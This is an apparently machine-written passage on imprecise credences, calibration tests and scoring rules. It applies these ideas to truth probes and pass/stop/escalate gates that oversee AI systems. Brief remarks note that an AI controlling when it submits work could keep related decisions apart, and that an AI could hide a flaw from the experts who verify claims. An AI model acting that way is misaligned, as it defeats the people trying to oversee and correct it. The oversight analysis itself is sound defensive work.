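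Elga argues against the other two proposals using the example of Sally, who cares only about money. He compares a situation where she is offered bet B after refusing bet A with one where she is offered only bet B. Taking or refusing bet B has the same financial consequences in both situations, and her beliefs about H are the same, so he thinks rationality can't require her to take it in one but not the other. Sally would have a reason to keep a plan if she minded breaking it, but by assumption she doesn't. Elga compares a rule against breaking plans that has no further reason behind it to a rule against breaking mirrors.

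His conclusion is about perfect rationality, and he allows that theories of imprecise credence may still describe how people who aren't perfectly rational should act. Overseers aren't perfectly rational, but they want to avoid passing up a guaranteed gain.

### Predicting the second choice

In 2010 Elga counted Gamma-maximin among the rules that permit refusing both bets. Elga withdrew this in the errata, because someone who follows the rule and looks ahead takes both. The method is backward induction, which means working out the last choice first. For a range of 0.25 to 0.75, the worst cases are as follows:

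| First choice | Then take bet B | Then refuse bet B |
|---|---|---|
| Took bet A | 5 | −3.75 |
| Refused bet A | −3.75 | 0 |

The person will take bet B if they took bet A and refuse it if they refused bet A. The first choice is therefore between a guaranteed 5 and a guaranteed 0, so they take bet A. Sally's case is no objection to this. Bet B removes a risk for someone who already holds bet A but creates one for someone who doesn't, and a follower of Gamma-maximin cares about that difference.

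Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, proves that this works for any range, provided the person is certain that they will later choose rationally, remember their first choice and keep the same range for H. He also notes that refusing both bets doesn't break the usual ban on choosing a dominated option, because the person never chooses directly between taking both bets and taking neither. Under the same conditions, E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance still permit refusing both. These rules permit either answer to bet B after bet A is gone, so looking ahead doesn't settle the first choice.

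Foresight removes Elga's original problem for Gamma-maximin, but the rule still has others, such as leading people to pay to avoid free evidence. Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, raise a similar objection to almost any rule that ranks all options but treats known and unknown chances differently. For example, someone might prefer betting on a fair coin landing heads to betting on a claim H, and also prefer betting against heads to betting against H. Assuming that people ignore possibilities their evidence has ruled out, Elga and Gustafsson prove that at least one of these preferences will disappear or reverse once the person learns whether the coin and H "match" (heads and true, or tails and false), whatever the answer is.

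A worked example shows how someone using Gamma-maximin loses money this way. Suppose they hold a ticket that pays 100 dollars if a coin lands heads, minus a fee of 1 dollar, which gives it a worst-case value of 49. A bet of 100 dollars on H has a worst-case value of 25. Once they learn whether the coin and the claim match, the probability of heads also ranges from 0.25 to 0.75, so the ticket's worst-case value falls to 24 and they will swap it for the bet on H. They foresee this swap and dislike it, so they pay another dollar to avoid the news and keep the ticket, which lowers its worst-case value to 48. They could have kept the ticket without paying that dollar by declining to swap. *Money Pumps for Agents Who Are Ambiguity Averse or Ambiguity Seeking*, a summary of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that a full case for irrationality would also have to show that people with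 other preferences can avoid such losses.

Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, raises a different objection to the foresight reply, that people with imprecise credences usually can't predict their own bets. When they are offered odds within their range, they decide on a whim and could easily have decided otherwise. She thinks we call their credences imprecise because of this instability. A good theory should therefore explain why ordinary people waver over single bets but would never refuse both of Elga's bets.

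Mahtani argues that precise credences don't explain why refusing both bets is foolish either. If having precise credences guarantees stable betting, then nearly everyone is irrational, and not just by some ideal standard. If it doesn't, precise credences can't provide the explanation. She finds explanations based on planning or sequences of choices more promising, provided that only some series of choices call for a plan. But defenders of those explanations would still have to answer Elga's argument about Sally.

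### Looking ahead without a prediction

Sud (2013), in *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, proposes a rule that requires people to know only what they will be permitted to do later, not what they will do. An action is permitted only if it belongs to some sequence of actions, starting now, that is E-admissible as a whole. If one available action guarantees such a sequence while another puts it at risk, the rule forbids the second.

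With a range of 0.25 to 0.75, taking both bets is best for probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6, and taking only one is best for the rest of the range. Refusing both is never best. Someone who takes bet A will end up with a combination that is best for some probability in the range, whether or not they take bet B. Someone who refuses bet A might refuse bet B too and end up with neither. The rule therefore requires them to take bet A, after which bet B is optional. The rule ignores past choices, so it treats Sally the same way in both situations, and for a single decision it is the same as E-admissibility. Sud proves that it avoids every puzzle of this kind that consists of a finite series of two-way bets on one claim.

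Then he constructs a puzzle that it can't handle. A contestant picks door 1, 2 or 3, then door 4, 5 or 6, and receives the contents of both. Each cell gives the total in dollars if the claim is true, then the total if it is false.

| | Door 4 (4, −4) | Door 5 (−4, 4) | Door 6 (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door 1 (9, 5) | 13, 1 | 5, 9 | 11, 7 |
| Door 2 (5, 10) | 9, 6 | 1, 14 | 7, 12 |
| Door 3 (8, 7) | 12, 3 | 4, 11 | 10, 9 |

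Whether or not the claim is true, doors 1 and 5 together pay less than doors 2 and 6. Doors 3 and 5 also always pay less than doors 2 and 6, and doors 2 and 4 always pay less than doors 1 and 6. Sud's contestant has a range of 0 to 1, but E-admissibility permits all three later doors even with a range of 0.25 to 0.75. Each of the first three doors can therefore lead to a pair that is certainly worse than another, so looking ahead doesn't help. This limitation matters to overseers who can approve, block or send a case to review, because they also have three options at each step.

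Ranges can lead to incoherent choices with only two options if the first choice changes what the options are worth in the second. In a case that Sud credits to Seamus Bradley, someone chooses which of two bets gets a small bonus, then chooses between the bets. Because their credences can't rank the bets, they may add the bonus to one and then take the other, which they could have had with the bonus.

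In July 2026, one commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested treating Elga's bets as a single choice among four options and ruling out "neither". As the commenter later conceded, this is close to Elga's proposal about sequences, and it doesn't explain why someone who has already refused bet A must take bet B. Another reply to Elga there was that taking bet A first removes any risk of ending up with neither. This gives the same advice as Sud's rule, but the argument is weaker than it looks, because someone who takes bet A and then refuses bet B loses 10 dollars if H is true, which is worse than taking neither bet. The commenter responded by setting aside the cases in which neither first choice is certain to do better.

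Bradley objects that solutions like Sud's forbid the choices that motivated credal sets. Suppose someone bets on two draws, with replacement, from Ellsberg's urn, in which a third of the marbles are red and an unknown share are blue. They prefer known chances, so they choose red over blue for the first draw and "not red" over "not blue" for the second. These two bets have a total expected value of 1/3 + 2/3 = 1. If $b$ is the probability of blue, betting on blue and then "not red" is worth $b + 2/3$, which is more than 1 if $b$ is above 1/3. Betting on red and then "not blue" is worth $4/3 - b$, which is more than 1 if $b$ is below 1/3. Choosing the known chance both times is therefore worse than one of these alternatives unless $b$ is exactly 1/3, in which case all three are equal.

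Sud's rule therefore can't justify a real preference for the cautious sequence. Neither can Susanna Rinard's theory, which rules out any sequence that no member of the credal set supports, or Moss's, in which people normally keep acting on the same member from one choice to the next. All three solve Elga's puzzle by tying both choices to one probability function, which is also why they fail here. Gamma-maximin with foresight handles both puzzles, but Bradley dislikes it for other reasons, including that it requires people to rank every pair of options.

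Bradley and Steele (2014) argue in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that Elga demands too much. As Bradley later summarises their view, a decision rule is at fault if it requires someone to take a sure loss, but not if it merely permits one. E-admissibility passes this test because it always lets someone choose as if the probability were 0.5 and take both bets. This may satisfy a philosopher who asks whether imprecise credences are compatible with rationality, but it doesn't solve the practical problem, because overseers who follow the rule can still end up with neither bet.

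### Whole plans, single steps and rectangular sets

Overseers can solve a series of decisions in two general ways. They can list every complete plan, apply their decision rule once to the whole list and stick to the result, or they can start from the last decision and work backwards, expecting to follow the rule again at every step. *Subtree perfectness, backward induction, and normal-extensive form equivalence* (2011) calls the first method the normal form and the second the extensive form, and studies when they agree. The two methods lead to equally good results with precise probabilities and expected utility, but they may not with credal sets.

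In Elga's case, choosing a whole plan at the start solves the problem. All six decision rules discussed earlier reject "neither" when the options are the four complete plans "A only", "B only", "both" and "neither". The difficulty is getting the agent to follow the plan it chose.

A small decision tree shows how the two methods can conflict. It is based on an example by Teddy Seidenfeld, which *Partially Ordered Preferences in Decision Trees* (Kikuti, Cozman and de Campos, 2005) analyses. Overseers toss a fair coin and, after seeing the result, treat a claim as true, treat it as false or send it to human review. As before, a correct verdict is worth 1, a wrong one 0 and review 0.4, and the claim's probability ranges from 0.25 to 0.75. A plan specifies one of the three options for each result, so there are nine plans. The table gives the worst-case expected utility of four of them (the last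 column is explained below).

| Plan | Original set | Rectangular set |
|---|---|---|
| True if heads, false if tails | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| True either way | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| True if heads, review if tails | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| Review either way | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Overseers who use Gamma-maximin to choose a whole plan will pick between the two verdicts by coin toss. If they choose step by step, they always end up with review, because once the coin has landed they face the original choice between the two verdicts and review, and Gamma-maximin selects review. Kikuti and colleagues find it strange that Gamma-maximin rejects each verdict after the toss but accepts the combination of the two before it. E-admissibility avoids this conflict here because it excludes review and permits any combination of verdicts, whether overseers choose a whole plan or choose step by step.

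Another solution is to change the credal set. The economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider showed in 2003 that, for Gamma-maximin, the whole-plan and step-by-step methods agree if the set is rectangular. This means it contains every combination of one member's probabilities for the first result with the members' probabilities after each possible result, even if these come from different members. In the example, let $p_h$ be the probability of the claim after heads and $p_t$ its probability after tails. In the original set these are always equal. A rectangular set lets each take any value from 0.25 to 0.75 separately. The plan that follows the coin is then worth

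$$0.5\,p_h + 0.5\,(1 - p_t)$$

which can be as low as 0.25, with $p_h$ = 0.25 and $p_t$ = 0.75. Review now has the best worst case under both methods.

The drawback is that the set now includes probability functions under which a fair coin is strong evidence about a software change, which neither probe suggests. Rectangularity can also hide what the probes agree on. In the consistency-check example, the probes agreed about S1 until the result came in, but a rectangular set would give S1 the wider range from the start. Overseers would then have no reason to change their decision after the check, but only because they had already discarded the probes' agreement. The set also has to match the order in which results arrive, so changing the order of the checks may require a different set.

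Rectangularity doesn't help permissive rules with Elga's bets either. The agent learns nothing between the two bets, so every credal set is trivially rectangular in this case, and E-admissibility still permits refusing each bet.

A practical drawback of whole plans is that there are so many of them. If each three-way choice follows a yes/no result, one round gives nine plans, two rounds give 729 and three give about 4.8 million. Kikuti and colleagues work step by step for this reason.

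### Separate reviewers and automated policies

All these methods are harder to apply when different people make the decisions. Sud discusses a version in which one twin decides on bet A, the other decides on bet B, and the first twin gets all the money. His rule lets the first twin refuse bet A because it covers only a person's own future choices, and he thinks the result is not clearly irrational. Perhaps neither twin is to blame, but a company whose reviewers decide separately still misses out on the 5.

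Telling each reviewer about earlier decisions helps Tuesday's reviewer but not Monday's. If Monday's reviewer has booked the repair team, Tuesday's reviewer can see that releasing the product now guarantees a gain of 5, and will release it under Gamma-maximin. But Monday's reviewer has a reason to book the team only if they know about Tuesday's decision and can rely on Tuesday's reviewer to follow the same rule. Mahtani's objection is strongest here, since people are even worse at predicting their colleagues' whims than their own.

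A simpler remedy is for all reviewers to use the same fixed weights for the probes. With equal weights, both reviewers would give H a probability of 0.5, the repair team and the release would each be worth 2.5, and the reviewers would choose both. Elga's complaint about strict rules has little force against such a convention, because the company needn't say that the evidence requires exactly 0.5. The weights have to apply to the probes' full outputs, because taking the midpoint of each interval separately could lead to the incoherent bets that Moss found. Fixing the weights also means that the range no longer affects the choice, and its only use is to warn reviewers when their choice depends on the weights.

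An automated policy is in a better position because it is a fixed procedure that takes the probes' outputs and the decisions made so far and returns an action. Its designers can predict its later choices from its code and compare complete policies before deploying one. The policy does not revise its plan along the way, so nobody has to explain why it should keep to it.

Evaluating a policy as a whole also helps when the decisions concern different claims. In an earlier example, the first probe gave probabilities of 0.25 that the access controls were intact and 0.75 that the audit log was, and the second probe gave the reverse. Suppose relying on either protection gains 15 if it is intact and loses 10 if it isn't. Considered separately, each decision to rely on a protection has a worst-case expected value of −3.75, so an agent using Gamma-maximin declines both. But a policy of relying on both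 has an expected value of −3.75 + 8.75 = 5 under either probe. Unlike the profit from Elga's bets, this gain isn't certain, since both protections could be damaged. The calculation also requires knowing which probabilities came from the same probe. With only the two intervals, both claims could have a probability of 0.25, and relying on both would have a worst-case expected value of −7.5.

Fixing a policy in advance has limits too. The designers have to know which decisions depend on the same claim or on the same disagreement between probes, and an AI that controls when it submits its work might be able to keep related decisions apart. Human overrides can also undo the benefits. If the best policy in the coin example treats a claim as true after heads, a supervisor who applies Gamma-maximin to that one case will want to send it to review instead. Doing this every time lowers the policy's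 value from 0.5 to 0.4. Supervisors should still step in when they have evidence that the policy didn't take into account. If they just dislike how a verdict looks on its own, it would be better to reconsider the policy for all future cases.

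## How can one test whether the reported ranges are any good?

All the decision rules take the range for a claim as given. In the software example, approving a change is worth 10 if its claim is true and −20 if it is false, so a range of 0.7 to 0.9 makes approval the best option under every rule. But if only 60% of the claims given this range are true, each approval loses 2 on average.

A single claim can't show that its range is wrong. It turns out to be true or false, and either can happen whether its probability was 0.6 or 0.8. Overseers can therefore test ranges only in groups. Suppose they verify 200 statements that all had a range of 0.7 to 0.9. If the ranges were right, about 140 to 180 of the statements should be true, but only 120 are. If each statement had a probability of exactly 0.7, the standard error of the observed share would be

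$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{200}} \approx 0.032$$

The observed share of 0.6 is about three standard errors below 0.7. A shortfall this large would happen by chance less than once in 500 tries, and even less often if some of the probabilities were above 0.7, so the ranges fail the test.

This calculation assumes that the statements are independent. If they came in 20 batches of ten, and the statements in each batch were always all true or all false, the overseers would have only 20 independent observations. The standard error would then be about 0.10, and the same shortfall could easily be due to chance.

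The statements in a group needn't all have the same range. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, calls a group of ranges calibrated if

$$\sum_i \underline{p}_i \ \le\ \sum_i y_i \ \le\ \sum_i \overline{p}_i$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if statement $i$ is true and 0 if it is false. If this holds among cases with the same payoffs, their total utility lies between the totals calculated from the lower and upper probabilities. For 200 software changes with a range of 0.7 to 0.9, approving them all should yield between 200 and 1,400. With only 120 true claims, it yields 120 × 10 − 80 × 20 = −400.

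The result depends on how overseers group the statements. Suppose 100 of them are about access controls and all 100 are true, while the other 100 are about audit logs and only 60 are true. The total of 160 out of 200 is well within the limits, but the range is too low for access controls and too high for audit logs. If a damaged audit log does more harm than damaged access controls, overseers who test only the combined group could badly misjudge their losses.

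### Looking for a calibrated average

Adding up lower and upper probabilities uses only the ends of the ranges. In *On the Calibration of Probabilistic Classifier Sets*, Mortier, Bengs and colleagues (2023) test the whole credal set. They call a set of classifiers calibrated if at least one weighted average of its members, using the same weights for every input, is calibrated.

Their test first estimates how much calibration error chance alone would produce. It picks weights at random, treats the resulting average as the true probability, generates artificial labels from it and measures the average's calibration error on those labels. It repeats this many times. For a test at the 5% level, the threshold is the error that only 5% of these runs exceed. The test then searches for the weights with the smallest calibration error on the real labels, and rejects the set if even that error is above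 the threshold.

Mortier and colleagues applied the test to four image datasets, with two network architectures each, and to two biological datasets, for ten settings in total. They compared single networks with sets of ten networks trained from different starting weights, and with sets of ten predictions from one network, produced by randomly switching off parts of it (dropout). They tested for both confidence calibration, which concerns only the probability of the class that the classifier predicts, and classwise calibration, which concerns the probability of every class.

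| Predictor | Rejected for confidence calibration | Rejected for classwise calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Dropout, 10% switched off | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Dropout, 60% switched off | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Ten separate networks | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The ten separate networks do best, but their plain average can still be poorly calibrated. On the image dataset CIFAR-10, with the smaller architecture, the plain average had a confidence calibration error of 0.168 and an accuracy of 83%. Using the weights that passed the test cut the error to 0.015 but lowered accuracy to 76%. A set can also pass with low accuracy. In the same setting, the 60% dropout network passed for confidence calibration with an accuracy of only 30%.

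Using the same weights for every input is a serious limitation for truth probes, because probes that work only in their own subjects would need different weights for each subject. In *A Calibration Test for Evaluating Set-Based Epistemic Uncertainty Representations*, Jürgens, Mortier and colleagues (2025) train a small neural network to choose the weights for each input, then test the resulting combination on separate data. In simulations, the earlier test usually rejected calibrated sets less often than its significance level allowed, and it detected fewer uncalibrated ones than the new test. The new test's false alarm rate was closer to the intended level, though sometimes above it.

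On real images, Jürgens and colleagues tested three kinds of ensemble, each with two architectures and two measures of calibration error. The test rejected 4 of the 12 combinations on CIFAR-10 and 8 of 12 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten. On CIFAR-100, it rejected all six ensembles with a measure based on squared error but only two with one based on log loss. Replacing the flexible weights with a plain average of the members changed none of the 24 verdicts.

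### Why passing isn't enough

Overseers would ideally like a credal set to be valid, which Jürgens and colleagues define as containing the true probability for every input. A valid set always contains a calibrated combination, so a set that fails the test is not valid, barring statistical error, but a set that passes may still be invalid.

For example, suppose one probe gives every claim a probability of 0.4, another gives every claim 0.6, and half of the claims are true. The equal-weighted average of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, so the set passes. But suppose half of the claims come from an AI system whose claims are true 90% of the time, and the rest from one whose claims are true 10% of the time. The range of 0.4 to 0.6 is then wrong for both systems. The set still passes if the weights can vary, because equal weights are still allowed.

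Validity is also hard to define for truth probes. A claim about existing software is already true or false, so someone who knew all the facts would give it a probability of 1 or 0, and a range of 0.7 to 0.9 contains neither. Höltgen argues that there are no true probabilities to uncover, because every probability depends on which information a method uses and how it turns that information into a prediction. If so, overseers can reasonably ask only that the ranges match the frequencies in every group they can identify and care about. Testing the two AI systems separately would reveal that the range of 0.4 to 0.6 is wrong.

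### The range that always passes

A range of 0 to 1 is calibrated for any group of statements, as Höltgen notes, because the share of true statements is always between 0 and 1. Such a range can also pass a test that looks for a calibrated weighted average of the probes. If a set contains one probe that always outputs 1 and another that always outputs 0, and 60% of the statements are true, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give every statement a calibrated probability of 0.6. More generally, adding a probe to a calibrated set can't make it uncalibrated, because the old weighted averages are still available. *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (2014) likewise finds that the obvious extension of calibration to sets is a very weak requirement.

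The test must therefore also take the width of the ranges into account. Hofman and colleagues, who introduced the method of shifting one model's scores up and down, use two measures. Coverage is the share of inputs for which the credal set contains the true probabilities. Efficiency is 1 minus the average width of the ranges, so a range of 0.7 to 0.9 has an efficiency of 0.8 and a range of 0 to 1 has an efficiency of 0. Lowering the relative-likelihood threshold generally raises coverage and reduces efficiency, and the right balance depends on how harmful a missed probability is compared with a vague report.

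A report can be calibrated and narrow without helping anyone tell true statements from false ones. For example, overseers who know that 60% of the statements in a group are true could give every statement a probability of exactly 0.6. This report is calibrated on the whole group and has zero width. For single probabilities, a good scoring rule penalises both poor calibration and a failure to separate true statements from false ones. A similar rule for ranges would be convenient.

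### Can a score reward honest ranges?

A scoring rule gives a forecast a number that depends on what happens. It is strictly proper if forecasters always expect to do best by reporting exactly what they believe. Squared error has this property for single probabilities. Someone with a credence of 0.7 who reports $r$ expects a penalty of

$$0.7(1-r)^2 + 0.3r^2$$

which is smallest at $r = 0.7$. An honest report has an expected penalty of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for reporting 0.5.

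Extending this to ranges by averaging the penalties of the two ends would reward people for hiding their uncertainty. The midpoint always has a smaller squared error than the two ends have on average, as it did for 0.25 and 0.75, so anyone who wanted a good score would report the midpoint instead of the range.

A different scoring formula would not solve the problem. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved in 2012 that no scoring rule with ordinary numerical scores is strictly proper for imprecise forecasts, and Schoenfield's argument about accuracy is a related result. Singh, Chau and Muandet give an easy-to-follow version in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025). They call a rule proper if an honest report has at least as high an expected score as any other report under every probability in the forecaster's credal set. A strictly proper rule must also give the honest report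 a higher expected score under at least one of those probabilities. They prove that no rule is strictly proper, and that a proper rule must give every forecast the same score.

Suppose a scoring rule for yes/no claims is proper. Let $a$ be its score for the report "0 to 1" when the claim is true, and $b$ its score for the same report when the claim is false.

1. Someone whose range is 0 to 1 must expect to do at least as well with that report as with a report of exactly $p$, even if the probability is $p$. Someone with a credence of exactly $p$ must expect the reverse. So under $p$, both reports have the same expected score, $pa + (1-p)b$.
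2. This holds for every $p$, so the expected score of honest precise forecasters follows a straight line as $p$ changes.
3. Any fixed report, such as 0.7, also has an expected score that follows a straight line. It meets the honest line at $p$ = 0.7, but it can't rise above it anywhere, or someone would do better by lying. Two straight lines that meet between 0 and 1 without crossing must be the same line.

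A report of 0.7 therefore gets the same scores, $a$ and $b$, as a report of "0 to 1". So does a range such as 0.25 to 0.75, because step 1 applies to every probability in it. This means the rule can't distinguish an informative report from an empty one.

Developers choose which probes to keep and how strictly to prune them. If they tune these choices to improve a score that rewards false precision, the ranges will be too narrow, even though the probes' outputs don't respond to the score.

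### Telling the forecaster how the range will be used

Singh and colleagues think the problem arises because a forecaster with a range can't always rank two reports, since one may be better under some probabilities in the range and worse under others. In their solution, the decision-maker tells the forecaster how she will use the range to make her decision, for example by averaging over it or by looking at the worst case. The forecaster then receives a share of the utility that results from her decision.

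Announcing one fixed rule for acting on a range doesn't give a forecaster enough reason to report the range truthfully. Suppose overseers use a claim's probability to decide how much review it needs, and they lose $(r-p)^2$ if they allocate the review that suits a probability of $r$ when $p$ would have been right. If they announce that they will always average the two ends of the range, a forecaster with a range of 0.25 to 0.75 gets the same score by reporting 0.5. Singh and colleagues prove that this problem affects every fixed rule that respects unanimity, meaning that the rule never ranks an option below another if the first is at least as good under every probability in the range.

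They therefore have the decision-maker announce only a distribution over rules and draw one after receiving the report. In the example, the overseers could draw a weight $\lambda$ for the upper end, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. If the forecaster reports 0.25 to 0.75, the overseers act on $0.25 + 0.5\lambda$. A forecaster who uses the same weight to resolve their own uncertainty considers this exactly right. If they report 0.5 instead, they expect an average loss of

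$$\int_0^1 (0.5\lambda - 0.25)^2\, d\lambda = \frac{1}{48} \approx 0.021$$

so honesty is now strictly better. Singh and colleagues prove the general result for weighted averages of this kind, provided that every weight is possible and each probability has a single best option.

The range also has to affect the decision. If overseers can only approve or block a software change, the reports "0.7 to 0.9" and "0.8" always lead to approval, so any share of the resulting utility rewards both equally. The scheme also requires forecasters to judge their own reports by the weight the overseers draw. A forecaster who privately settled on 0.5 would expect to lose 1/48 by reporting the range. The earlier impossibility result still applies to someone who refuses to adopt any weights. The scheme therefore avoids the result by adding information about the decision, which seems reasonable for oversight,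 where a range is meant to inform a decision.

In *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, Fröhlich and Williamson (2024) score a range by the loss from the decision it leads to. They assume that the person who receives the range picks the option with the best worst case, as under Gamma-maximin. They also assume that the data come from several sources with different probabilities, and they judge performance on the source where it is worst.

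Suppose a batch of claims comes from one of two AI systems, whose claims are true 25% and 75% of the time, and overseers can't tell which. If only squared error matters, a decision-maker who minimizes worst-case loss will act on 0.5 when given the range 0.25 to 0.75. Reporting 0.5 gives the same loss, and no other report does better in the worst case, so the range adds nothing. But neither system's claims are true 50% of the time. This illustrates one of Fröhlich and Williamson's main findings, that the forecast with the best score need not be calibrated.

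They also find that ranges may be necessary if the forecaster doesn't know the decision in advance. In the earlier example, the choice is between treating a claim as true, treating it as false and sending it to human review, which is worth 0.4. With the range, a worst-case decision-maker chooses review and gets 0.4 from either system. With a report of 0.5, either verdict looks better than review, but whichever one she picks is worth only 0.25 for one of the two systems. Different people may use the same probe report for different decisions, which is a good argument for giving them the range.

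A third approach changes what the score measures. Konek (2019), in *IP Scoring Rules*, called for accuracy-based foundations for imprecise probability. Konek (2023), in *Evaluating imprecise forecasts*, proposed rules that average two kinds of error, roughly accepting bets that aren't worth taking and failing to accept ones that are. Someone using a range of 0 to 1 would hardly ever make the first error but would often make the second. The rules therefore explicitly penalize vagueness, although someone still has to decide how much each kind of error should count.

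### How credal predictors do in benchmarks

To measure coverage directly, researchers need to know the true probabilities. They usually take a dataset in which many people labelled each item, and treat the share of votes for each label as its true probability. If 70 of 100 people call a blurry image a cat and 30 call it a dog, the credal set should contain the distribution that gives cat a probability of 0.7 and dog 0.3.

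In 2026, Hofman and colleagues compared their score-shifting method with five other credal predictors in this way. On CIFAR-10 images, it beat three of them, including the credal wrapper, on coverage and efficiency combined. On ChaosNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, it did about as well as the best alternatives. Its main advantage there was that a user could get almost any level of coverage by changing the likelihood threshold, whereas each of the other methods could reach only high levels or only low ones. The credal wrapper could reach only low levels. Recording the highest and lowest outputs of several probes is essentially the same method, so ranges made that way may also have low coverage.

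The benchmark of the software library *probly*, also from 2026, tests whether credal sets and other descriptions of uncertainty help with practical tasks. When an image classifier could abstain on the cases it was least sure of, an ordinary single model was hard to beat. Several ensembles clearly outperformed the single model at detecting images unlike the training data. The second result is more encouraging for probes, because overseers want a range to widen when a claim is unfamiliar.

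The benchmark also tested whether a model's uncertainty can guide the choice of which examples to label next. On tabular data, no method beat using a single model and labeling the examples where its top two classes were closest in probability. Most methods did no better than a single model trained on randomly chosen examples. On CIFAR-10 the ensembles did beat the single model, but mainly because they were already better classifiers. Overseers who can verify only a few claims, and plan to choose those with the widest ranges, should therefore compare this strategy with verifying claims at random.

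Nobody seems to have run such a benchmark on truth probes, and the usual method of treating people's votes as the truth would be risky. It makes sense for an ambiguous image, whose label depends largely on how people see it. But votes on a claim about software measure what people believe, so a probe that tracks human opinion would get excellent coverage even on claims that most people get wrong.

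### Labels for the claims that matter

Tests on trusted labels show how ranges behave on claims that overseers can verify. Höltgen points out that expecting calibration to continue on new cases requires an inductive argument that they are relevantly like the old ones. That argument is usually strong for a weather forecaster going from one summer to the next. But overseers must argue from easy claims to hard ones, and probes often transfer poorly to unfamiliar kinds of statement.

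The easy claims may not test the ranges that matter. If two probes disagree only on hard claims, their range for each easy claim is a single number. Those numbers may be perfectly calibrated, but that is no evidence that a range of 0.25 to 0.75 for a hard claim is right.

Overseers could pay experts to verify a sample of hard claims, but wide ranges are difficult to refute. With 50 verified claims, each given a range of 0.25 to 0.75, a test at the 5% level rejects the ranges only if at most 7 or at least 43 of the claims are true. If the real frequency of true claims were 0.2, just outside the range, overseers would need to verify about 440 independent claims to have an 80% chance of rejecting the ranges.

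The claims to be verified should be sampled at random, because experts who choose them will tend to pick the ones they can settle quickly. The experts' labels also have to be correct. If an AI has hidden a flaw from the experts too, they will label a false claim as true, and the test will favour the probe that predicted what they would conclude.

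## Do interval reports suit the people and systems that oversee AI?

Three kinds of user might receive a report from truth probes. An automated gate has to pass or stop an action, often within seconds. A human reviewer looks at the cases the gate can't settle, and an auditor checks afterwards whether the whole system made sensible decisions. Probability ranges help the gate least and the auditor most. The evidence on whether they help the reviewer is mixed, and little of it concerns ranges of probabilities specifically.

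### Pass, stop or escalate

In the software example, approving a change is better than blocking it if the claim's probability is above 2/3. A gate can therefore approve the change if the whole range is above 2/3, block it if the whole range is below 2/3, and otherwise send it to a reviewer.

The threshold depends on the payoffs. If a good change gains 10 and a bad one loses $L$, approving is better when

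$$p > \frac{L}{L + 10}$$

Suppose a bad change loses 10 on a test server, 20 on the company's website and 90 on its payment system. The thresholds are then 0.5, 0.67 and 0.9.

| Range | Test server (0.5) | Website (0.67) | Payment system (0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70–0.95 | pass | pass | escalate |
| 0.65–0.70 | pass | escalate | stop |
| 0.25–0.75 | escalate | escalate | stop |
| 0.10–0.40 | stop | stop | stop |

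The width of a range doesn't determine whether a case needs review. The payment system's gate can stop a change with a range of 0.25 to 0.75 straight away, while the website's gate has to escalate one with a range of 0.65 to 0.70.

A gate with a single threshold doesn't need the range. It could compare each probe's output with the threshold and abstain when some are above it and others aren't. The lowest output is above 2/3 exactly when all of them are, so this gate would pass, stop and escalate the same changes as one that used the range. Abstention has also worked in medical imaging. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) describes an experiment with 1,500 models in which equally valid models gave conflicting predictions for the same images. Ensembles that could abstain produced fewer conflicts and were more accurate.

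The range becomes useful when users have different thresholds. At the website's threshold, claims with ranges of 0.25 to 0.75 and 0.65 to 0.95 both lead to abstention. The payment system should stop the first and escalate the second, but its operators couldn't distinguish them if the report contained only "abstain".

A range also shows which cases more labels could settle. The labels could show which probe to trust, which would help when two probes output 0.25 and 0.75 but not when both output 0.5.

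### 1,500 cases and 500 reviews

Suppose the website's gate screens 10,000 changes a month and escalates the 15% whose ranges contain its threshold. Reviewers then receive 1,500 changes but have time for only 500. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) notes, citing earlier research, that models that perform almost equally well tend to disagree most near decision boundaries. The number of escalated cases could therefore be larger than expected from the ranges' average width.

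The company has to decide what to do with the other 1,000 changes. If each has a range of 0.25 to 0.75, approving them all without review has a total expected utility between −12,500 and 2,500, while blocking them all gives 0. Blocking avoids the possible loss, but we should expect between 250 and 750 of the blocked changes to be good. In *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, Han, Yan and Zhang (2026) warn that excessive blocking also builds pressure to override or disable a monitor. They recommend always reporting how many good actions the monitor rejects alongside how many bad ones it catches.

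Reviewing the widest ranges first would be a mistake. If the company blocks every change it can't review, a reliable review gains 10 whenever it lets a good change through, so its expected gain is $10p$. This is between 6 and 7 for a range of 0.60 to 0.70, and between 0.5 and 7 for a range of 0.05 to 0.70. If both ranges come from the same two probes, and the same probe gives the lower probability each time, reviewing the change with the narrower range has at least as high an expected gain, whatever weights the probes deserve.

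Each review also produces a label for a hard claim, which can matter more than the change itself. Suppose 900 of the 1,500 ranges contain the threshold only because one probe disagrees with all the others. Reviewing a random 50 of these changes might show whether that probe or the others are wrong. If it did, the company could settle the remaining 850 together and have 450 reviews left for the other 600 changes. To find such groups, the company needs each probe's output, because the lowest and highest numbers don't show which probe produced them.

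The company could also drop probes until only 500 ranges contained the threshold. Reviewers would then have time to check all 500 cases, but how much time they have isn't evidence about which probes track the truth.

### How current monitors use probes

Recent monitoring research usually combines several probe outputs into one score. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) train probes to detect when a language model says something it believes to be false. For their simplest detector, they train a linear probe on each of six layers, spread between 30% and 90% of the model's depth, and average the probes whose training loss is below 0.6. Always answering 50/50 gives a log loss of 0.69, so this cutoff removes only probes that do little better than guessing.

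The average can hide a disagreement between layers. If four layers give a claim a probability of 0.9 and two give it 0.3, the average is 0.7, the same as for a claim that all six layers give 0.7. A gate with a threshold of 2/3 would pass both claims if it used the average, but it would escalate the first if it used the range, because 0.3 to 0.9 includes the threshold.

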